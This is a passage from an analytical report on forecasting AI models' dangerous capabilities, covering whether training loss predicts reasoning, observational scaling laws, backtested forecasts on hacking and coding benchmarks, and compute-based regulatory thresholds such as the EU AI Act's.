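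Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active for each token. Adding experts lowered training loss throughout, and scores on trivia questions improved as loss fell. Scores on grade-school mathematics problems improved only up to a point, and in some models then got worse even as loss kept falling. At the same training loss, models with more active experts were better at mathematics. The researchers found a similar reversal for code.

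The two studies disagree partly because they label tasks differently. Both used HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Jelassi and colleagues count it as reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorisation. In Nakamura and colleagues' models, HellaSwag scores followed loss closely.

The two findings about mathematics disagree, but they come from different measures of loss. Jelassi and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and measured their loss on mathematical text. Nakamura and colleagues used one broad mix, about a quarter of which was mathematics. Both findings could be right if loss on mathematical text tracks mathematical reasoning better than loss on a broad mix does. The chess results also fit this explanation.

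Nakamura and colleagues suggest that each expert learns from fewer tokens as the number of experts grows, which hurts reasoning more than recall. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the experts, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. The researchers expect that a larger training set could move the peak to more experts, so the decline past it may be rare in models trained on many trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised mathematics scores, but the models with too many experts still fell behind.

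### Looped models

A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times. It does as much computation as a deeper model but has fewer parameters, which reduces storage.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped models with a 24-layer model of 1 billion parameters, training each on 250 billion tokens. All the models in the table do the same amount of computation per token. The simple reasoning tasks involve tracing assigned values, such as finding d when a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b.

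| Model | Perplexity | Loss (nats) | Recall | Mathematics word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 2.00 | 11.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 2.07 | 9.3% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 2.17 | 6.7% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| 24 layers, trained to resemble a loop | 7.38 | 2.00 | 12.5% | 36.4% | 57.2% |

The 12-layer looped model had a higher loss than the ordinary model but did better at mathematics. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, an ordinary model with about half the compute would have the same loss as the looped model, so a forecaster who looked only at loss would have wrongly ranked the looped model below the ordinary one at mathematics. Recall, however, got worse as loss rose.

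The last row is the cleanest comparison in the study because its loss is almost the same as the ordinary model's. Saunshi and colleagues kept all 24 layers separate but added a penalty during training that pushed successive groups of layers to become similar. The score on word problems rose by seven percentage points. Of the five versions of the penalty they tried, this was the best at mathematics. The other four scored 31.0% to 32.8%, still above the ordinary model, though one did worse than the ordinary model on the simple reasoning tasks.

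Later work has not clearly confirmed looped models' advantage in reasoning. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 ordinary and looped models with matched computation. Running a block of layers four times was worth only about 1.9 separate blocks, and the looped models' loss was 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than the ordinary models'. The researchers found no consistent difference in mathematics or simple reasoning. However, the largest models in their main experiment used about one-seventieth of the compute in Saunshi and colleagues' runs, and may have been too weak to show a difference. Schwethelm and colleagues call the relationship with reasoning unresolved.

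*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also describes the controlled comparisons as mixed. It cites one striking success, HRM-Text, a related model with 1 billion parameters that cost about $1,500 to train. HRM-Text is competitive on reasoning tests with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Its training text was partly synthetic, so the architecture may not fully explain this result.

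### From loss to a multiple-choice score

Even if loss tracked reasoning perfectly, a multiple-choice test might not show it, because the wrong answers affect the score too. In the calculation that Schaeffer and colleagues traced, the score depends on the correct answer's share of the probability that the model gives to all the options:

share = p(correct) / (sum of p over all the options)

Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The correct answer has 50% of the total probability of the four answers, and the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.04, so its loss on that answer is 0.69 nats lower. But it has also learned that one wrong answer is plausible, and raises that answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.05. The correct answer's share falls to 40%, and the model gets the question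 wrong. Measures that give partial credit for probability, such as the Brier score, have the same problem because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked at one question at a time, while Du and colleagues found very high correlations on several multiple-choice tests by averaging over whole tests, where many of the ups and downs cancel out. The two results need not conflict, because a forecast for a broad exam can be fairly good even when a forecast for any one question is poor. Averaging helps less with a dangerous task that depends on a few particular steps.

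### Post-training and longer answers

Pretraining loss is fixed once pretraining ends, so it can't explain later gains in reasoning. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) measured such gains using distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. A 235-billion-parameter teacher answered the same prompts twice, once directly and once with written reasoning first. The researchers trained two copies of each smaller model, one on each kind of answer. Both copies started from the same base model, so they had the same pretraining loss.

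The table gives their scores on open-ended mathematics problems. The last column is the overall share of the first copy's errors that the second copy avoided.

| Parameters | Trained on direct answers | Trained on written reasoning | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7% | 22.4% | 6% |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1% | 43.7% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 39.9% | 55.4% | 26% |
| 7 billion | 45.0% | 66.3% | 39% |
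| 14 billion | 53.6% | 74.7% | 45% |

Learning to reason in writing raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 21 points, while doubling the model's size without written reasoning raised it by fewer than nine. The 3-billion-parameter model with written reasoning scored slightly higher than the 14-billion-parameter model without it.

These gains required more compute for both training and use, because answers with written reasoning were 5 to 20 times as long. When Boizard and colleagues compared models with equal compute instead of equal size, training a larger model on direct answers was usually the better choice. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model without written reasoning did about as well on these problems as a 1.5-billion-parameter model with it, and the larger model took less compute to train. Written reasoning became competitive only on open-ended tasks, and mainly in models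 of at least 7 billion parameters.

The students also got help from a much stronger teacher, so their gains don't show what their own pretraining could have supported. Written reasoning sometimes lowered scores, too. After training on mathematics alone, the smallest model scored 31.8% on general open-ended questions with direct answers and 8.2% with written reasoning.

Anyone who forecasts reasoning from loss has to assume a post-training method and an amount of computation per answer. This also applies to cyber operations, where larger token budgets and targeted training both produced large gains without changing pretraining loss.

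### Whether stronger base models gain more

A defender of the premise can reply that post-training builds on abilities the base model already has. If base models with lower loss gain more from post-training, loss still predicts which models end up best, even though it doesn't predict how good they become.

Boizard and colleagues' mathematics results support this. The reduction in errors never fell as models grew, and it rose from 6% in the smallest to 45% in the largest. The models also stayed in the same order. Their results on general open-ended questions don't support it, because the reduction varied between 22% and 37% with no trend. Stronger base models may gain more only on tasks that take many steps.

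Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test on about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the attainable score after post-training, meaning the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They then checked whether an estimate from one period still held for the next period's models. It did on four of six benchmarks, where the share of later models scoring no higher than the estimate was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Two of those four, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, consist largely of reasoning problems, so the stability wasn't limited to recall.

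On hard mathematics, later models kept exceeding the estimate. The rise was mostly among models with a lot of pretraining compute, with little sign of it among the rest. As the reply predicts, better post-training helped most where pretraining had been most extensive. Post-training also has much more to add in mathematics than on a broad knowledge exam, because base models were already close to the attainable score on the exam but far below it in mathematics.

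The rise is also a reason not to use loss to forecast the level of a skill. A forecast from the early data would have correctly predicted which models would lead in mathematics but greatly underestimated their scores. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics over the period they studied, and from 15% to 52% on the knowledge exam. Better post-training can't explain all of this rise, because developers also now train models of a given size on more text.

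The study is a limited test of the premise for two reasons. It relates scores to pretraining compute instead of loss, and compute is only a rough substitute because better data or a better architecture can lower loss with the same compute. Its estimates of attainable scores also come mostly from models that anyone can download. The companies with the strongest closed models may spend much more on reinforcement learning, so the attainable scores that looked stable may not apply to their models.

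### Why losses from different models are hard to compare

Published losses aren't a reliable way to compare two companies' models, even if both companies measured them carefully, partly because average loss per token depends on the tokeniser. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage of 1,000 characters, for a total loss of 500 nats each. If one tokeniser splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the average losses are 2.0 and 2.5 nats per token, so the first model looks better even though both predict the passage equally well.

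Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this problem. Both models then have a loss of 0.5 nats per character, or about 0.72 bits.

Differences in the text are harder to correct for. Code is usually more predictable than prose because much of it follows fixed patterns. Suppose two models each have a loss of 1.0 nats on code and 2.5 on prose. If code makes up 20% of one company's test text and 50% of the other's, their average losses are 2.20 and 1.75 nats. On Du and colleagues' scale, one model would be right at the threshold for exam questions and the other well past it, although they are equally capable. The 2.2-nat threshold therefore can't be applied to a model with a different training mix or tokeniser.

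Testing both models on the same text removes that difference, but the model whose training text is more like the test text still has an advantage, which may have nothing to do with reasoning. For example, a model trained mostly on web pages could have a lower loss on web pages than a better reasoner trained mostly on scientific papers. The comparison is even less reliable if one model's training data included the test text.

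Nakamura and colleagues cite earlier work in which losses on different collections of text followed a regular curve. A researcher who has trained several models on each collection may therefore be able to convert a loss on one collection into a loss on another, but an outsider with only one published loss from each company cannot make that conversion.

### Where the premise holds

Average loss is a good guide to reasoning when a developer changes only the scale and keeps the text, tokeniser, architecture, post-training and amount of computation per answer fixed. Du and colleagues kept nearly all of these fixed, and loss predicted well how their models ranked on both recall and reasoning. A developer can measure how reasoning improves as loss falls in small models and extend the curve to a larger one, if the small models are already past any threshold.

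Average training loss is not a reliable measure of general reasoning when comparing models with different training recipes. Among Saunshi and colleagues' models, a change in training raised mathematics scores by seven points but left loss almost the same. Among Nakamura and colleagues' models, lower loss sometimes came with worse mathematical reasoning. Changes to post-training have had larger effects than either, and developers make such changes with nearly every release.

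Forecasts that ignore these changes will probably be too low more often than too high. Developers test their training recipes on mathematics and code and keep the ones that work best, so a new recipe will usually produce better reasoning at a given loss than the one it replaces. A curve fitted to last year's models would then underestimate how well this year's models reason, even if it predicted their loss exactly.

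## What a forecast of dangerous capability should measure

A forecaster who doesn't trust average loss could track something closer to the danger, such as whether a model can finish a simulated attack. But the measures closest to the danger are usually available last, and some take so long to collect that developers have released a newer model by then.

| Target | Earliest it is available | What it mainly measures |
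|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Before training, as a prediction from smaller models | General skill mixed with common knowledge |
| General-ability score | After post-training, or earlier as an extrapolation from past models | General skill and broad knowledge |
| Domain loss | During pretraining | Facts and written know-how in one subject |
| Recall test | During or soon after pretraining | Rare facts that the model has memorised |
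| Complete tasks | After post-training for a model alone, often months later for people using it | All the ingredients together |

### How each target can mislead

Average loss hardly changes when post-training or a larger token budget makes a model more dangerous, or when a developer has filtered out the hazardous facts. A forecast based on loss therefore underestimates the danger in the first two cases and overestimates it in the third. A general-ability score reflects post-training but not filtering, and it can underestimate the danger of a model that specialises in biology or hacking.

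A developer can measure domain loss early, and it would reveal heavy filtering, but learning a single fact barely changes it. Suppose that five tokens in a 1,000-token article state a crucial fact, and a model that learns the fact raises its probability for each of those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss falls by 2.2 nats on each of the five tokens, but by only 0.011 nats on average over the article. A model that has merely become better at imitating scientific papers might lower its loss by 0.05 nats on every token, which is more than four times as large an improvement. A fall in domain loss could therefore be a false alarm, and a model could learn a dangerous fact while domain loss hardly moved. A developer could avoid both errors by scoring only the tokens that state the facts, but this would be a test of recall rather than a measure of domain loss.

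A low score on a recall test understates the risk if the model will have a search tool, and a high score can overstate it because the model may be unable to use what it knows or may refuse to. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models and found that those with similar hazardous knowledge differed markedly in how well their safeguards held up. A knowledge score is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a model as deployed to the public.

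Performance on complete tasks is the best evidence, because weakness in any required ability lowers the score. Shorter tests can miss such weaknesses. On tasks that test single security skills, AISI found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. On the 32-step corporate network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models in cybersecurity.

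Testing a model on a complete task can still give false reassurance if the evaluators use too small a token budget or poor tools, or a false alarm if the simulated network is easier to attack than a real one. The results are also noisy. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Results from trials with human participants, such as the Active Site trial, may also describe models that are already out of date.

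### Observational scaling laws

Companies with closed models rarely publish their training compute or loss, so outsiders need another way to forecast. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed using public benchmark scores. An ordinary scaling law requires a series of models built in the same way, but most developers release only a few sizes, so they pooled 77 open models from 21 families. They assumed that all the models share a few underlying abilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

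The method has four steps:

1. Collect the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers used eight, which covered general knowledge, everyday inference, mathematics and programming, among other things.
2. Reduce the scores to a few principal components. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variance. The second gave extra weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly to programming. Together the three explained about 97%.
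3. Fit a curve that predicts the score on a harder task from these components, using only the weaker models.
4. Put a stronger model's components into the curve, and compare the prediction with the score it really got.

The curve is S-shaped, so predictions stay between 0 and 1:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's components, and a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are constants fitted to the weaker models. Within one model family, each component rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A developer can therefore estimate a planned model's components from smaller models in the same family, then use the curve to forecast its score on the harder task before training it.

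Ruan and colleagues tried this on tasks such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, where earlier researchers had described ability as appearing suddenly with scale. For most of these tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 larger ones. The components predicted the larger models' scores more accurately than compute did, as Kearns also notes. They then published their curves, and the predictions held up well for 20 newer models they collected afterwards.

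They also predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from much weaker models, using only tests in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. Programming weighed heavily in these predictions. This supports the idea that skill at tasks with many steps follows general ability, but the evidence is thin, because the researchers tested the predictions only on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one set of agent tasks and only on GPT-4 for the other. The tasks also didn't depend on rare hazardous facts.

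### How accurate the forecasts have been

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested several forecasting methods using 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted each method to older models and checked how accurately it predicted the results of newer ones. The forecasts in the table assume that the new model's value on each predictor is already known. The Chatbot Arena rating is based on people's choices between two models' answers.

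| Predictor | Root-mean-square error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 6.8 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 8.0 |
| Pretraining compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

In a real forecast, the general score is also unknown. Pimpale and colleagues predicted the leading models' scores more accurately when they first extrapolated a measure of general ability, the first component, from release dates. The error was 8.2 points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted the scores directly from release date and 11.9 when they predicted them directly from compute. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so errors may be larger for a forecast a year ahead.

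In February 2025, the researchers also predicted scores for January 2026 on three agent benchmarks, so we can now check their forecasts. Cybench contains tasks from professional hacking competitions, SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix, and RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems on which human experts score 1. The forecasts used Chatbot Arena ratings because most leading models have one. One set of forecasts assumed a simple agent program, and the other assumed the best publicly known setups.

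Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best results by the end of 2025 and the median predictions that 421 survey respondents had made for that year.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple program | Forecast, best setups | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

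The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. With the best setups, the forecast for programming was 6 points too high, while the forecast for hacking was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the new reasoning models and might be too cautious. But faster general progress can't fully explain the low hacking forecast, because the programming forecast was too high. A more likely reason is that few people had yet tried hard to get good results on Cybench, so the data for the "best setups" understated what models could do. That reason doesn't apply to the survey respondents, whose forecasts were off by even more.

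The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. That one event doesn't show that 30% was wrong, but Epoch AI read the respondents' reasons and found that they hadn't expected models to give non-experts meaningful help. So in both dangerous subjects, the respondents' errors made models seem safer than they were.

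*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) covers more benchmarks but doesn't try to predict a year ahead. It uses 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, using two factors worked best, with a median error of 4.6 points.

They then treated 27 models as new releases and predicted their scores using only older models and a few of each new model's own results. The median error was 9.2 points with one known result and 4.8 with five. The second figure understates the error because they counted the known results as predictions with no error. CyberGym, a security test, was one of the benchmarks most closely tied to the second factor, so a single general score would probably predict it less well than most other benchmarks.

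The most important limitation for safety is that the method can't reliably predict the performance of a model whose pattern of strengths is unlike that of any other model in the data. A model with unusual training in biology or hacking could easily have such a pattern.

*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) reports a small test on physical tasks, in which ranking six AI systems by their average public capability scores gave the same order as ranking them by their best results over 17 rounds of attempts. A random order would match one time in 720. But a correct ranking doesn't show how well anyone could predict the level each system would reach.

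### An example with three generations of models

The formula P = k × s^n shows when a forecast of general skill is enough by itself. Suppose a dangerous task has 20 steps (n), and three generations of a model have per-step reliabilities (s) of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. Each generation's chance of success (P) then depends on the chance that the needed facts are available (k).

| Access to facts | k | P when s = 0.80 | P when s = 0.90 | P when s = 0.97 |
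|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered training data | 0.8 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Filtered data, no lookup | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| Filtered data, with lookup | 0.6 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

In every row, the third generation succeeds about 47 times as often as the first. Suppose a forecaster has tested the first two generations, both unfiltered, and correctly predicts that s will reach 0.97. The forecast for the third generation will be 0.44, which is right as long as the new model has the same access to the facts as the old ones.

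If the developer filters the third generation's training data and gives it no search tool, that forecast is 16 times too high. The new model is then less likely to succeed than its predecessor (0.03 against 0.10), even though it reasons much better. If someone later connects it to a search tool, its chance of success rises to 0.33 without any further training or any change in its average loss.

A forecast from recall alone would be worse in the unfiltered case, where k is 0.8 in all three generations. Scores on a closed-book test would therefore stay the same while the chance of success rose from under 1% to 44%.

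Small errors in the forecast of skill, s, also matter, because the formula raises s to the 20th power. If s were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the unfiltered model would succeed 35% of the time, and if s were 0.98, it would succeed 53% of the time. If filtering also removed know-how, so that the filtered model's reliability reached only 0.93 in this subject, its chance of success with lookup would be 14% instead of 33%.

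### Forecasting skill and facts separately

It makes sense to forecast general skill and check separately whether the necessary facts will be available. A forecaster can extrapolate a general-ability score and use an observational scaling law to convert it into expected results on long, harmless tasks. The forecaster should state what post-training and token budget they assume.

Whether a model can get the facts it needs depends partly on what the developer decides before training, such as whether to filter the data and whether to give the finished model a search tool. Evaluators can sort these facts by whether a model could infer them, look them up or learn them only by experiment. Once the model exists, they can test its recall with and without the search tool. If anyone will be able to download the model, evaluators should assume that some users will connect it to a search engine or train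 it on the missing text.

Facts can also become available after a model is finished. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes but not yet sent them to users. A published fix helps show where the flaw is, which an attacker would otherwise have to discover. For tasks like this, k can rise suddenly without any change to the model.

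The next step is to check the combined forecast on complete, harmless tasks with a similar structure. Suppose the forecast for the filtered model with lookup is 33%, but the model succeeds in only 7 of 50 attempts, or 14%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The evaluators can then put all the needed facts in the prompt. If missing facts were the only problem, success should rise to about 54%, which is 0.97^20. If it rises only to about 23%, the reliability per step is about 0.93, and the model is worse in this subject than its general skill would suggest. The forecaster can use 0.93 for later models, at least until one of them outperforms the resulting forecast.

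Calibration is harder for laboratory work because the result depends on the person as well as the model. Few groups could repeat a trial like Active Site's for every new model. A cheaper option would be to take the performance gap between assisted novices and models working alone from an older study and apply it to the new model's results. But that gap may shrink as models get better at noticing users' mistakes, so this method could underestimate how well novices would do with the new model.

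Forecasters also need a way to notice when the trend has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimate an attainable score that only 2% of models should exceed, and they point out that a new training recipe would push more than 2% of later models above it. For example, a forecaster would expect one of the next 50 models to exceed the estimate. If five did, chance would be a poor explanation, and the forecaster would need to refit the estimate.

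This works for a large population of open models, but waiting for 50 models is risky when a single one could be dangerous. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, and they came from two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer could run a full set of tests straight away on any model with unusual training, whatever its general score. That would include models with heavy reinforcement learning on code, extra biological data or a new architecture.

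Even a careful forecast needs a margin for error. The forecast for Cybench was 66% and the result was 82%. On the S-shaped curve that Pimpale and colleagues used, an equally large miss would turn a forecast of 10% into a result of about 21%. One bad forecast is a rough basis for choosing a margin, but this was a real forecast in a dangerous subject, and it was too low, which is the unsafe direction.

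### A simpler rule for weaker models

All this is a lot of work for a small company whose model is far behind the best ones. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example policy that such a company could adapt, lets developers rely on cheap tests as long as three conditions hold:

- The model is below a general-capability threshold, a list of scores on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The scores should be safely below those of the best models of early 2024.
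- The model also scores well below those models and human experts on low-cost tests in dangerous subjects, such as questions about laboratory protocols.
- Nobody has specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

The draft leaves the actual threshold scores blank. A model has to be below every score on the lists, so strength in a single benchmark is enough to fail. If any condition fails, the developer has to start more thorough evaluations. It then repeats them at least every six months, and for any model with four times the effective compute of the last one tested. (Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra compute.)

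The formula is a good argument for this kind of rule. The chance of success can't be higher than s^n, even for a model that knows every fact. At a per-step reliability of 0.80, that limit is about 1% for a 20-step task. A low general score can therefore rule out a danger without anyone checking which facts the model knows, although a high score can't establish one. The rule also reserves expensive laboratory trials for models that the score can't rule out.

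The argument is weaker for short tasks. With three steps instead of 20, the same model would succeed about half the time if it had the facts, so a single missing fact could be all that prevents a user from succeeding. The argument is also weaker when attempts are easy to repeat and success is easy to recognise, as is often true in cyber operations. If the roughly 1% chance applied independently to each attempt, a hundred attempts would have about a 69% chance of producing at least one success.

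These gaps are a reason to keep METR's other two conditions. The tests in dangerous subjects could catch a model that has unusual knowledge despite a modest general score, and the condition on training data covers specialised models directly. METR describes simple benchmarks as only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities, so it recommends setting the thresholds conservatively.

It also applies to fewer developers than it once did. The best downloadable models are far beyond the level of early 2024, so a company that builds on one would probably be above the threshold from the start. METR could choose a later date, but raising the threshold just because the best models had improved would defeat its purpose. Evaluators would first have to show that models of that later level weren't dangerous.

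### When compute is no longer a good proxy

A rule based on training compute is even simpler, because a government can apply it before the model exists. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A US executive order used a threshold of 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Very large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators can keep track of the few companies that can carry them out.

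Caputo objects that such rules rely on pretraining scale being the main source of new capabilities. If reasoning methods and longer computation per answer provide more of the gains, a model could become dangerous while staying below the threshold. More companies might also reach the frontier, and regulators would find them harder to watch than a few large ones. Caputo was unsure whether the Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" would cover the new methods.

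Under the Act, the European Commission can also classify a model by evaluating it or by deciding that its capabilities are equivalent. Caputo argues that the compute figure will still matter most in practice, because officials can't evaluate every model and need a way to choose which to examine.

Caputo wrote in January 2025, amid disputed reports that larger pretraining runs were giving disappointing results. The criticism doesn't depend on those reports, because large gains have come from elsewhere. GLM-5.3 improved at exploit writing through post-training alone, so a threshold for pretraining compute would have treated it the same as its predecessor. Counting post-training compute would help in cases like this one, but not when a user gives a finished model ten times as many tokens to work with.

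Compute thresholds also produce false alarms, since a large model may have been trained inefficiently or on carefully filtered data. Caputo recommends more transparency from developers and closer monitoring of data, new algorithms, and the compute that models use after training. Regulators could still use compute to decide which planned models to ask about first. Once a model exists, its test results are better evidence of what it can do than the size of its training run.
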